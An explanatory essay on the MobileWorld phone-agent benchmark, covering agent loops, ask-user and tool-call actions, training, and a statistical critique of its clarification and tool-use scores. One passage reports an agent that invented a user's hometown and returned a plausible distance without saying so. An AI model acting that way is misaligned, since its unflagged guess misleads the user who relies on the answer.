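# Why end-to-end GUI agents score low on clarification and tool-use tasks, and what the scores show

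## How GUI agents work and how they are tested

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates a phone or computer through its graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons, menus and text fields that a person would use. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to text a friend, and the agent taps, scrolls and types until the message is sent. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traces the automation of screen work back to robotic process automation, in which programmers wrote a rule for each step and had to rewrite the rules whenever the workflow changed. Current agents replace the rules with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes text and images as input and produces text.

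Whether a GUI agent can ask its user a question or call a tool outside the screen depends on how its developers connected the model to the phone and what they trained it to do.

### The agent loop

An ordinary program, usually called the harness, sits between the model and the phone. Together they run a loop:

1. The harness stores the user's instruction and takes a screenshot.
2. It sends the model the instruction, the screenshot and a history of what has happened so far.
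3. The model outputs one action as a short piece of structured text, for example a tap at a certain point.
4. The harness carries out that action on the phone, waits for the screen to settle and takes a new screenshot.
5. The old screenshot and the action join the history, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the model outputs an action that marks the task as finished or impossible, or when it reaches a step limit.

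Researchers write this down as a partially observable Markov decision process. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileWorld*, define it by five items, $(S, O, A, T, R)$, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, give the rule by which the agent picks its action at step $t$:

$$a_t = \pi(I, o_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

In words:

- $S$ is the set of possible states. A state is everything that is true of the phone at one moment, including the messages in its database and the apps that are closed.
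- $O$ is the set of observations. An observation $o_t$ is what the model receives at step $t$, mainly the screenshot.
- $A$ is the action space, the list of actions the agent is able to output.
- $T$ is the transition function. Given a state and an action, it returns the next state.
- $R$ is the reward, 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
- $I$ is the instruction, and $h_t$ is the history of earlier actions and observations.
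- $\pi$ is the policy, which here means the model itself.

"Partially observable" means the screenshot shows only a small part of the state. A phone number saved in the contacts app does not appear on the messaging screen, so the agent has to look for it or have it in the history from an earlier step. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

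In this scheme, the user's only role is to write the instruction $I$. If a fact is not in $I$, on the phone, or reachable from the phone through the internet, the agent cannot find it by tapping. It needs an action in $A$ that fetches the fact from elsewhere.

### Two designs and one tap

Suppose an agent has typed a text message and now only has to press "Send". GUI agents handle this last tap in two different ways.

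In an end-to-end agent, one model reads the screenshot, works out that the message is ready, finds the button and outputs a tap with coordinates, such as (985, 2210) on a screen 1080 pixels wide and 2400 high. The harness then taps that point. Many papers call this a "native" agent; *GTA1* (2025) gives OpenAI's computer-using agent and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use as examples.

A planner-executor framework splits the work between two models. In the version that Kong and colleagues built, the planner is a general-purpose model such as GPT-5. It receives the screenshot and outputs an action. If the action is a click, the planner describes the target in words, such as "the 'Send' button at the bottom right corner", instead of giving coordinates. The harness passes the description and the screenshot to a smaller model, the executor, which returns the point for the harness to tap. The executor's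 prompt offers only one action, a click at $(x, y)$, so the executor is not used when the planner outputs a scroll, wait or type action. *CoAct-1* (2025) describes the split as one between what to do and where on the screen to do it.

Finding the "where" is known as grounding. Zhou and colleagues define it as predicting a point $(x, y)$ for a described element, and in training they count the prediction as correct if the point falls inside the rectangle that the element occupies:

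$$x_l \le x \le x_r \quad \text{and} \quad y_l \le y \le y_r$$

where $(x_l, y_l)$ and $(x_r, y_r)$ are opposite corners of the rectangle. An agent may know perfectly well that it should press "Send" and still miss the button. It may also hit every button it aims at and have no idea which one to press.

Qin and colleagues argue that frameworks rely on prompts and workflows that experts write by hand, and that they tend to break on unfamiliar tasks. *ClawGUI* (2026) adds that early pipelines, which chained separate modules, let errors accumulate from one module to the next. End-to-end models avoid the handwork but need data on whole workflows in which perception, reasoning, memory and action appear together. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people have seldom recorded such data. *OmegaUse* (2026) reports a shift towards end-to-end agents in recent work, while *GTA1* found that a planner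 paired with a grounding model was competitive with them on OSWorld, a test on desktop computers.

The two designs differ less than they appear to, because both contain a general vision-language model. UI-TARS, for instance, started as Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, and the MAI-UI agents of Zhou and colleagues started as its successor, Qwen3-VL. The model in an end-to-end agent has had a great deal of further training on screens, while a planner usually runs as its developer released it.

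### The action space

The harness looks only for a command in a fixed format, with an action type from a fixed list, in the model's output and executes it. The table below compares the action list of Kong and colleagues with that of *AndroidWorld*, an older phone benchmark (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024).

| Purpose | Actions | On AndroidWorld's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Touch and type | `click`, `long_press`, `scroll`, `input_text` | Yes |
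| Move around the phone | `navigate_home`, `navigate_back` | Yes |
| Let the screen load | `wait` | Yes |
| Give the user a result | `answer` (text) | Yes |
| Declare the task complete or infeasible | `status` | Yes |
| Ask the user something | `ask_user` (text) | No |
| Call an external tool | `mcp_call` (tool name, parameters) | No |

An agent whose format has no "ask the user" action cannot ask. Many agents write a line of reasoning before each action, and the model may well write there that it lacks Kevin's email address, but the harness does not forward that line to anyone. The `answer` action is mostly no substitute, because it is meant for delivering a result. In the planner prompt of Kong and colleagues, `answer` ends the task at once. The agent can therefore only search the phone, guess, or declare the task infeasible. If the task requires the missing address, the agent will almost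 certainly fail, even if the same model would have asked for the address in a chat window. For this reason, Kong and colleagues did not test agents without an ask action on the tasks that need one.

`ask_user` lets the agent get a missing fact from the user. The model outputs the action with a question as its text, the harness passes the question to the user (in a benchmark, usually another language model that plays the user), and the reply goes into the history. The fact is then part of $h_t$, and the agent can type it like any other.

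`mcp_call` does something similar for software. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for letting models call external programs. A program that offers tools in this format is an MCP server. In the set-up of Kong and colleagues, the harness first puts a specification of each relevant tool into the model's prompt. The model calls a tool by outputting its name and parameters. The server then runs the tool and sends back structured data, which joins the history alongside the current screenshot. For example, an agent that has to email someone the latest changes to a software project on GitHub can fetch the list of changes with one call, then open the mail app and write the message through the graphical interface.

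Zhou and colleagues want this because some jobs cannot be done through a phone's screen at all, and because long sequences of screen actions are fragile. For example, if each step succeeds 98% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, an agent completes a 25-step task only about 60% of the time. Replacing fifteen of those steps with one reliable call would raise the success rate above 80%.

The idea of mixing taps with direct function calls predates the use of MCP on phones. Rawles and colleagues provided a few functions outside the main action list, such as one that sends a text message, to support future research.

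Adding an action to the list only makes it available. Training mostly determines how often the model chooses it and whether it does so at the right moment.

### How developers train end-to-end agents

Training usually has two stages, and MAI-UI is a well-documented example of both.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect trajectories, which are recordings of a task from start to finish with a screenshot and an action at every step, and train the model to imitate them by making it more likely to output the recorded action in the recorded situation. Zhou and colleagues took tasks from app manuals, experts and public datasets, then created more by having a model change details, such as a date or price limit, or swap the objects involved. Human annotators and existing agents carried out the tasks on an emulator, a software copy of a phone. A judge model checked the agents'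 recordings and, when an attempt had failed, kept the correct actions before the first mistake. The team then had the newly trained model attempt tasks, added its good attempts to the data and trained it again, repeating this for several rounds. Such training can use a lot of data. Qin and colleagues trained UI-TARS on about 50 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text.

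In the second stage, reinforcement learning, there is no recording to copy. The agent attempts tasks on live emulators, up to 512 at once in the case of MAI-UI, and receives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, less a penalty if it repeats the same actions in a loop. Either a program that inspects the phone or a judge model determines whether the task is complete. (The combined method agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, so some of the rewards are wrong.)

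The algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimization, compares attempts at the same task with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group, 16 attempts in this case. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts succeed and ignore the loop penalty. The mean is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. Zhou and colleagues patched this by keeping a store of past successes and mixing some of them into such groups. The patch helps only where the agent has succeeded before. An action that a task requires,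 and that the agent never tries, gets no reinforcement from this procedure.

Developers can therefore teach an agent to ask questions or call tools through the recordings or the practice tasks. Zhou and colleagues included examples of both behaviours in their recordings.

### AndroidWorld and the idea of a task distribution

AndroidWorld, from Google DeepMind, has for some time been the standard test of phone agents. It has 116 tasks in 20 real apps, including a calendar, a note-taking app, an expense tracker and the phone's settings. The apps run on an emulated Pixel 6 whose clock is set to the same minute in October 2023 at the start of every task.

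Each task is a template with blanks. In one, the agent must send a given message to a given number in an app called Simple SMS Messenger. The benchmark fills in a random number and message and empties the phone's message database. The agent then has 12 steps to complete the task; step limits are roughly twice what human annotators needed. After the agent finishes, a program searches the database for a message with exactly that number and text. In other tasks, the agent must report information, such as the events in the calendar on a certain day, and the program compares its answer with the correct one. These checks are hard to pass without doing the task, and they work whichever route the agent takes.

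Everything the agent needs is either in the instruction or on the phone. Some instructions leave out a detail that the agent has to look up. For example, one task asks the agent to text a friend an event address that another friend has just sent, which the agent can read in the inbox.

Scores have risen fast. In 2024, Rawles and colleagues' best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks, while human testers completed 80%. By December 2025, MAI-UI, an end-to-end agent, had reached 76.7%, and Kong and colleagues had reported frameworks that scored above 90%.

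How well a score like this predicts performance on other tasks depends on the task distribution, which is the range of tasks on which developers train or test an agent and how often each kind occurs. AndroidWorld produces millions of different instructions by filling in blanks at random, but *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the benchmark changes names, numbers and dates without systematically varying features like the look of the interface or the data already in the apps.

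Even this narrow variation can change an agent's score. When Rawles and colleagues ran the same agent with three sets of random values, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. In the expense tracker, it could file an expense under "Housing", which was visible on the screen, but consistently failed with "Food", which required scrolling the list of categories sideways.

A test can move much further from the familiar distribution than that. It can use new apps or tasks that run through several apps in a row. It can also change which actions success requires, which seems to me the largest of the three changes. No AndroidWorld task requires the agent to ask the user a question, and the standard action list doesn't include a way to ask one, so an agent could score 100% there without its developers learning whether it would ask. Kong and colleagues built MobileWorld partly to include tasks that require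 actions such as asking the user.

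## The MobileWorld experiment and its results

Kong and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, released MobileWorld as a preprint in December 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2026. They built the benchmark mainly because the best frameworks had scored above 90% on AndroidWorld, which left little room to measure further progress. They also wanted to include apps that AndroidWorld lacks, such as an online shop and a workplace chat, and instructions as incomplete as the ones real users give.

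### The tasks and the phone

MobileWorld has 201 tasks of three types:

| Type | Tasks | What the agent needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-only | 116 | The screen | Delete one option from a poll on the social network Mastodon and rename another |
| Clarification | 45 | The screen and a fact that only the user has | Email "Hello" to Kevin, whose address is not on the phone |
| Tool use | 40 | The screen and an external tool | Look up the last three changes to a software project and email them to someone |

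Kong and colleagues' own name for clarification tasks is "agent-user interaction tasks", and for tool-use tasks "MCP-augmented tasks".

MobileWorld counts 20 applications. Its appendix lists 15 phone apps, including mail, text messages, a calendar and a file manager, so the other five are probably the five tool servers used in the tool-use tasks. In MobileWorld, 62.2% of tasks need at least two apps, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. The framework with GPT-5 as planner also took more steps, averaging 27.8 per task compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. Both averages include failed runs, so part of the difference may come from agents that made no progress but continued until they reached the 50-step limit.

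Kong and colleagues made the tasks long deliberately, asking their annotators to combine several difficulties in each one. An agent might have to read a figure from a badly laid-out PDF, remember a search result until it writes an email many steps later, add up the prices in a shopping cart, or use the phone's clock to work out what date "tomorrow" is. These difficulties occur in GUI-only tasks too.

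Commercial apps are hard to use in benchmarks because they require a login and nobody outside the company can see what has changed on its servers. Earlier benchmarks that used them therefore often had a language model judge whether a run had succeeded. Kong and colleagues avoided these problems by running open-source substitutes on their own machines: Mattermost in place of Slack, Mastodon in place of X, a modified copy of a Gmail lookalike, and a shop called Taodian that resembles Taobao. The emulated phone and the servers behind the apps run inside one container, a sealed software environment that other researchers can copy. Before each task, the harness restores a saved snapshot, so every agent starts with the same contacts, messages and files.

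When the agent stops, a program checks the end state in one of four ways:

- In 95 tasks it queries the database behind an app. If the task was to create a Mattermost channel called "reading", add everyone and greet them, the program looks for the channel, for all 11 members and for the greeting.
- In 74 tasks it inspects the phone's storage, for instance to see whether an alarm has the right time and ringtone.
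- In 22 tasks it compares the agent's written answer with the correct one. For a question whose answer is 12, it first strips out dates and times like "October 12" and "12:00", so that they cannot match by accident.
- In 10 tasks it reads a file in which a modified app has recorded what the agent did, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email.

A task scores 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. To make sure the tasks were possible, annotators did them by hand and sent back for redesign any task they failed five times. Kong and colleagues don't report a success rate for people working under the same conditions as the agents, though AndroidWorld does.

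### How annotators make a clarification task

A clarification task begins as an ordinary task with a piece cut out of it. Kong and colleagues use an email to Kevin as their example:

1. An annotator writes a complete instruction: send an email to kevin_zhang@example.com with the message "Hello".
2. The annotator deletes the essential fact. The instruction now asks the agent to email "Kevin".
3. The annotator checks that the phone does not hold the deleted fact. Kevin must not be in the contacts app with an address attached.
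4. The annotator gives the fact to a simulated user, which is a second language model, GPT-4.1.

The simulated user's prompt contains the full task goal and the deleted fact. It instructs the model to answer only from these, without making anything up, and to decline politely if a question is off the task or if it has nothing more to tell. It also gives the date as 16 October 2025, in case the agent asks. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0 so that its answers would vary little between runs.

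In a successful run, the agent opens the contacts app, finds no entry for Kevin, asks the simulated user for his address and then sends the email. The checking program reads the app's record of the email but doesn't check whether the agent asked a question, so an agent that typed the right address without asking would also pass.

Other clarification tasks leave more unspecified than a single address. In one, the user complains of a full schedule on 20 October and asks the agent to remove "a few events". The agent has to check the calendar before it can ask a sensible question. In the run that Kong and colleagues show, it lists the four events it found and asks which to delete and whether to remove a repeating event once or for good. The user replies by naming one meeting.

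A third instruction is to find the driving distance to Tianjin "from my hometown". An agent that couldn't ask the user questions entered Shanghai as the starting point and reported a distance. The answer looked reasonable, and the user could not have told from it that the agent had made up the hometown.

The simulated user is always available, stays on the subject and has the needed fact ready. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be impatient, answer vaguely or respond with their own requests.

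### How annotators make a tool-use task

For tool-use tasks, annotators instead start from a small task and add to it. They had five MCP servers with 64 tools in total. The server for GitHub, where programmers share code, has 26 tools. The others cover Chinese stock market data (16), maps and routes (15), scientific papers (4) and document processing (3).

An annotator reads a tool's description and a sample of its output, and writes a task that tools alone can complete, such as listing the past week's changes to Mastodon's source code. The annotator then adds a step that must be done on the screen using the tool's output, such as writing an email that summarises those changes.

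The prompt describes only the relevant tools, so the agent doesn't have to pick from all 64, but it may have to find what it needs in a very long reply. Kong and colleagues chose the tool half of each task to be non-trivial or error-prone to do through the screen. This condition is weaker than the one for clarification tasks, which they intended to be impossible without asking a question. For example, an agent could in principle open GitHub in the phone's browser and read the list of changes.

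The servers are live services outside the container, so their replies could change between runs. Kong and colleagues tried to limit this by asking about material that rarely changes, such as well-known papers and mature software projects, but they did not store the replies.

### Which agents faced which tasks

Kong and colleagues tested twelve systems. Three were planner-executor frameworks with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro as the planner. All three shared the same executor, a grounding model called UI-Ins-7B. The other nine were end-to-end models, for which the researchers took the developers' official code and adapted it to MobileWorld. (The number in a model's name, as in GUI-Owl-7B, is its approximate size in billions of parameters.)

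The researchers tested the frameworks and the three sizes of Qwen3-VL on all three types of task. To make this possible for Qwen3-VL, they added `ask_user` to its action list and described the tools to it in a format borrowed from OSWorld-MCP, a test of tool use on desktop computers.

The researchers left the other six end-to-end models unchanged. GELab-Zero-4B and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS already had an action for asking the user but could not call tools, so they took the clarification tasks and skipped the tool-use tasks. The two GUI-Owl models and the two UI-Venus models could neither ask the user nor call tools, so they took only the GUI-only tasks. As a result, the clarification scores cover five of the nine end-to-end models, and the tool-use scores cover only the three Qwen3-VL models.

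Kong and colleagues write in the main text that the other end-to-end models "universally fail to invoke MCP tools", but they explain in the appendix that they excluded those models from the tool-use tasks.

### Success rates

The table gives success rates in per cent, under the 50-step limit and with temperature 0.

| System | Overall | GUI-only | Clarification | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner-executor frameworks** | | | | |
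| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 55.6 | 24.4 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8 | 47.8 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| **End-to-end models** | | | | |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 20.9 | 26.3 | 32.4 | not tested |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 10.9 | 16.1 | 6.7 | not tested |
| UI-Venus-72B | 10.4 | 16.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 9.5 | 12.8 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.0 | 11.9 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
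| UI-Venus-7B | 5.5 | 8.5 | not tested | not tested |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 5.5 | 8.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.5 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 4.5 | 7.7 | not tested | not tested |

Every framework beat every end-to-end model in the overall column. On clarification tasks the groups overlap, because Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS scored higher than the Gemini framework.

Kong and colleagues compared the overall MobileWorld scores of five of the end-to-end models with their scores on AndroidWorld, an older benchmark. All five had solved between 63.7% and 66.3% of AndroidWorld's tasks. On MobileWorld, Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS scored 43 points lower and GUI-Owl-7B scored 62 points lower, though most of the drop appears even on GUI-only tasks.

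The overall column counts untested tasks as failures. GUI-Owl-7B's 7.7% on GUI-only tasks corresponds to nine successes, and nine out of all 201 tasks gives its overall score of 4.5%. The other three columns are therefore better for comparing models.

Some of the percentages in those columns don't fit the stated numbers of tasks. For instance, a score of 2.7% on tool-use tasks fits one success in 37 tasks, but no whole number of successes in the stated 40. The appendix to the ACL version mentions 198 evaluated tasks, so three tool-use tasks may be missing. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS's 32.4% on clarification tasks fits 12 successes in 37 tasks, but no whole number in the stated 45. If the eight missing runs were failures, its true score would be about 27%. GPT-5's overall score is also about four points lower than its three separate scores imply. A plausible reason is that the separate columns leave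 out runs that broke down for technical reasons, while the overall column counts them as failures, but Kong and colleagues don't discuss this.

The benchmark has also changed slightly since the experiment. Kong and colleagues now divide the 201 tasks on their public leaderboard into 117 GUI-only, 44 clarification and 40 tool-use tasks. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) finds the same number of GUI-only tasks in the released files.

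None of this changes the broad pattern, but with only 45 clarification tasks, small differences in score mean little. Each task accounts for 2.2 percentage points, and a score of 6.7% is three successes. The 95% Wilson interval for three successes in 45 attempts runs from about 2% to 18%, and for GPT-5's 28 successes it runs from 48% to 75%. The gap between GPT-5 and GELab-Zero-4B is therefore real, but the order of GELab-Zero-4B and the Qwen3-VL models could easily change on another set of tasks.

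The ACL version also reports task-by-task results for the three frameworks, the best systems in the study. All three solved the same 59 of the 198 MobileWorld tasks, and all three failed another 62, nearly a third of the total.

### Questions, tool calls and User Interaction Quality

A success rate shows whether the email reached Kevin but not whether the agent asked for his address. Kong and colleagues therefore counted how many questions each agent asked per clarification task and how many tool calls it made per tool-use task. Each figure is a mean over all tasks of its type, including those in which the agent asked no questions or made no tool calls.

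They also defined a combined measure, User Interaction Quality (UIQ), which rewards an agent for succeeding with few questions. For each clarification task $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $c_i$ be the number of questions it asked. The score for the task, $q_i$, is $s_i$ divided by $c_i$, or 0 if the agent asked nothing. The agent's UIQ is

$$\text{UIQ} = \frac{\sum_i q_i}{N_{\text{clar}} + N_{\text{extra}}}$$

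where $N_{\text{clar}}$ is the number of clarification tasks and $N_{\text{extra}}$ is the number of other tasks in which the agent asked the user something although it had no need to.

Take an agent that faces five clarification tasks:

| Task | Questions asked | Result | $q_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Success | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Success | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | Failure | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | Failure | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Success, by a lucky guess | 0 |

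Suppose the agent also asks a needless question in one GUI-only task. Its UIQ is then $(1 + 0.5) / (5 + 1) = 0.25$, although it succeeded in three of the five clarification tasks (60%).

These are the measurements for the eight systems that took clarification tasks:

| System | Questions per clarification task | UIQ | Tool calls per tool-use task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 framework | 1.11 | 0.40 | 2.23 |
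| Claude Sonnet 4.5 framework | 0.76 | 0.25 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro framework | 0.36 | 0.19 | 2.63 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 1.22 | 0.13 | not tested |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 0.37 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.38 |

Kong and colleagues point out that UIQ is below the clarification success rate for every model and take this as a sign of unnecessary questions, but the formula almost guarantees such a gap. UIQ cannot exceed the success rate, and the two are equal only if the agent asks exactly one question in every clarification task it solves and none in any GUI-only or tool-use task. A second question halves the credit for a task even when it is sensible, as it might well be in the calendar task. The size of the gap is more informative. The Gemini framework's UIQ is about three quarters of its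 success rate, while Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS's is well under half.

The Gemini framework had the best GUI-only score of all twelve systems, but it asked only about 16 questions in 45 clarification tasks, so it must have asked nothing in at least 29 of them. Kong and colleagues conclude that noticing a gap in an instruction and asking about it is a distinct capability that varies greatly between models that are otherwise about equally good.

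Agents that asked more questions did not reliably solve more tasks. GELab-Zero-4B asked as many questions as the Gemini framework but solved about a quarter as many clarification tasks. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS asked slightly more than the GPT-5 framework and solved about half as many. The mean number of questions doesn't show whether an agent asked one question in each task or six in a few of them, or whether the questions were the right ones. Even after getting the right answer, an agent still has to finish the task on the screen, and GELab-Zero-4B solves only 16.1% of tasks that need no question.

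Tool calls show a similar mismatch. The Qwen3-VL models called tools about as often as the frameworks did, and the 32B model made the most calls of all, but most of their calls failed because the tool names or parameters were wrong. The figures don't support Kong and colleagues' claim that more tool calls go with more success. Among the frameworks, Gemini made the most calls and had the lowest tool-use score, and Qwen3-VL-32B, with 3.84 calls per task, appears to have solved one task.

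### Successes without a question

Two of the Qwen3-VL results are hard to reconcile with the benchmark's design. The 32B and 235B models solved three (6.7%) and two (4.4%) of the 45 clarification tasks without asking the user anything. Both averaged 0.00 questions per task, and a single question would have raised that average to 0.02.

According to Kong and colleagues, deleting the information makes success "impossible without actively seeking clarification". In the ACL version, they support this by rerunning the clarification tasks without the `ask_user` action, and all models scored 0%. They do not name the models, and the surrounding analysis covers only the three frameworks, so the experiment may not have included Qwen3-VL.

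Guessing is the most likely explanation. An agent has almost no chance of guessing Kevin's address, but if a calendar has four events on the day in question, an agent that deletes one at random will sometimes pick the right one. An annotator may also have overlooked a copy of the deleted fact somewhere on the phone, or a checking program may have been too lenient. Kong and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy. It is small, at five successes in 90 attempts, and correcting it would lower the two models' scores. Still, it means a clarification score of a few per cent is not evidence that an agent can ask for the information it needs.

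### The authors' conclusion

Kong and colleagues also read through failed runs by hand, and many of the problems they found were unrelated to questions or tools. One agent, asked to rename a folder of files in date order, lost track of which ones it had done, began renaming them again and left the folder in a mess. Others picked the wrong items when adding up the most expensive products in a shopping cart, or made up a date for a lunch "tomorrow" instead of checking the phone's clock.

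The MobileWorld paper's main conclusion nonetheless concerns the new task types. The introduction to the ACL version says that end-to-end agents "exhibit capability collapse on novel task types" (a "stark" collapse in the preprint), since most score below 10% on clarification tasks and near 0% on tool-use tasks. It adds that the findings "underscore fundamental deficiencies in current architectures regarding active user interaction and tool-use". "Most" here means four of the five end-to-end models that took the clarification tasks, and three of those four are Qwen3-VL models of different sizes. The near-0% result comes from Qwen3-VL alone.

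MobileWorld gives two reasons for the gap between frameworks and end-to-end models. It argues that end-to-end models are not good enough at complex reasoning and coordinating several apps, and that they lack support for asking users questions and calling tools. From GPT-5's 62.2% on clarification tasks, it concludes that advanced reasoning is essential for working with a user.

Later end-to-end agents score far higher than the nine in this experiment. Zhou and colleagues, from the same laboratory, report that their largest model scored 51.1% on clarification tasks and 37.5% on tool-use tasks, while the best of the nine scored 32.4% and 5.4%. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.2% on clarification tasks for a framework built on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller gain over the GPT-5 framework's 62.2%.

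## The view that the scores largely reflect the test

A sceptic could accept every number in the results tables and still reject the phrase "capability collapse", which suggests that the agents worked well until a task required a question or a tool. On the sceptic's account, the agents had already mostly failed on longer ordinary tasks, and 45 clarification tasks are too few to show much about any further drop. Most of the arithmetic supports this account, but the number of questions each agent asked does not.

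### Most of the fall comes before the new task types

An agent that goes from AndroidWorld to MobileWorld's clarification tasks faces both harder tasks and incomplete instructions. MobileWorld's GUI-only tasks are harder but have complete instructions, so they can be used to separate the two effects. The table separates them for the five end-to-end models whose AndroidWorld scores Kong and colleagues report. Scores are in per cent and changes in percentage points.

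| Model | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld GUI-only | Change | Clarification | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.7 | 12.8 | −50.9 | 4.4 | −8.4 |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 63.9 | 16.1 | −47.8 | 6.7 | −9.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 64.2 | 26.3 | −37.9 | 32.4 | +6.1 |
| UI-Venus-72B | 65.9 | 16.4 | −49.5 | not tested | |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.3 | 7.7 | −58.6 | not tested | |

Qwen3-VL-235B loses 51 points while its instructions are still complete and 8 more when they are not, so about 86% of its fall comes before any new task type. For GELab-Zero-4B the share is 84%. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS actually does better on clarification tasks than on GUI-only ones. (Its AndroidWorld score appears under the name "UI-Tars-1.5", so the scores may belong to slightly different versions.)

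Measuring the drops in points exaggerates the difference between them, because a model that scores 12.8% can lose at most 12.8 more points. Qwen3-VL-235B loses four-fifths of its score at the first step and two-thirds of the remainder at the second, so the second drop is also substantial, though still smaller than the first.

Longer tasks probably explain a good part of the first step. Suppose that an agent has the same chance $p$ of getting each step right, and that one mistake ruins the task. With the GPT-5 framework's averages of 14.3 steps on AndroidWorld and 27.8 on MobileWorld, Qwen3-VL-235B's AndroidWorld score gives

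$$p^{14.3} = 0.637, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.969 \quad \text{and} \quad p^{27.8} \approx 0.42$$

Length alone would lower the model's score from 63.7% to about 42%, which accounts for 22 of the 51 points. This calculation is crude because the step counts come from a different agent and include its failed runs, and because real agents sometimes recover from a wrong tap. Still, an agent can lose a large part of its score because tasks are longer, even if they are not of a new kind.

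Far more of MobileWorld's tasks also need several apps (62.2% against 9.5%), but Kong and colleagues do not report success rates by number of apps, so it is unclear how many of the other 29 points this explains. Their figures for task length and number of apps cover all 201 tasks, and the GUI-only tasks may be somewhat easier than average.

The agents did fail these GUI-only tasks, so the low scores are not an artefact. But the tasks came with complete instructions and required no tool, so "collapse on novel task types" describes the failures poorly.

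### Tasks that the agents never attempted

The published drops of 43 to 62 points are larger than those in the table because they are based on overall scores, which count untested tasks as failures. An agent tested only on the GUI-only tasks would score 58% overall even if it solved all of them.

GUI-Owl-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B both have an overall score of 5.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B attempted the clarification and tool-use tasks and failed all of them, whereas GUI-Owl-32B never attempted any. (The overall scores of GUI-Owl-32B and the two UI-Venus models also imply one or two more successes than their GUI-only scores do, for no stated reason.)

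Several of the published GUI-only scores fit a total of 117 tasks, the count on Kong and colleagues' leaderboard, better than the 116 given in the paper. For instance, GUI-Owl-7B's published score of 7.7% matches nine successes in 117 tasks, whereas nine in 116 would be 7.8%. Using one total instead of the other changes the low scores by at most 0.2 points.

Someone choosing an agent might reasonably count an untested task as a failure, because an agent that cannot ask questions is no help with an incomplete request. This scoring is slightly misleading as a measure of ability. On GUI-only tasks, the five falls still range from 38 to 59 points. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS's 42 successes are 20.9% of all tasks and 26% of the 161 tasks of the types it was tested on. Even the higher figure is only about half of the GPT-5 framework's 51.7%.

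### How much 45 tasks can show

An agent's score on 45 tasks may lie well above or below its true success rate. The Wilson interval, about 2% to 18% for three successes in 45, estimates the range of true rates that fit the data. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ tasks, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

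with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Qwen3-VL-235B's two successes give about 1% to 15%, a range that includes 12.8%, the model's score on GUI-only tasks. The statement that most end-to-end models score "below 10%" is true of the scores on these 45 tasks, but it may not hold on another 45.

A more direct test is to assume that clarification tasks are exactly as hard as GUI-only ones. Qwen3-VL-235B should then solve 12.8% of 45 tasks, or about 6. It solved 2. The chance of solving 2 or fewer is

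$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{45}{k}\, 0.128^k\, 0.872^{45-k} \approx 0.002 + 0.014 + 0.045 = 0.061$$

or about 6%. Because the 12.8% is itself an estimate from 117 tasks, the more honest figure is about 10%. By the usual standards, this model's results do not establish that it found clarification tasks any harder.

The table repeats the simpler calculation for every end-to-end model that took the clarification tasks. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS's score fits 12 successes in 37 tasks, so its row uses 37.

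| Model | Successes expected if as hard as GUI-only | Actual successes | Chance of so few or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.8 | 2 | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.4 | 3 | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.2 | 0 | 1% |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 7.2 | 3 | 5% |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 9.7 | 12 | 85% |

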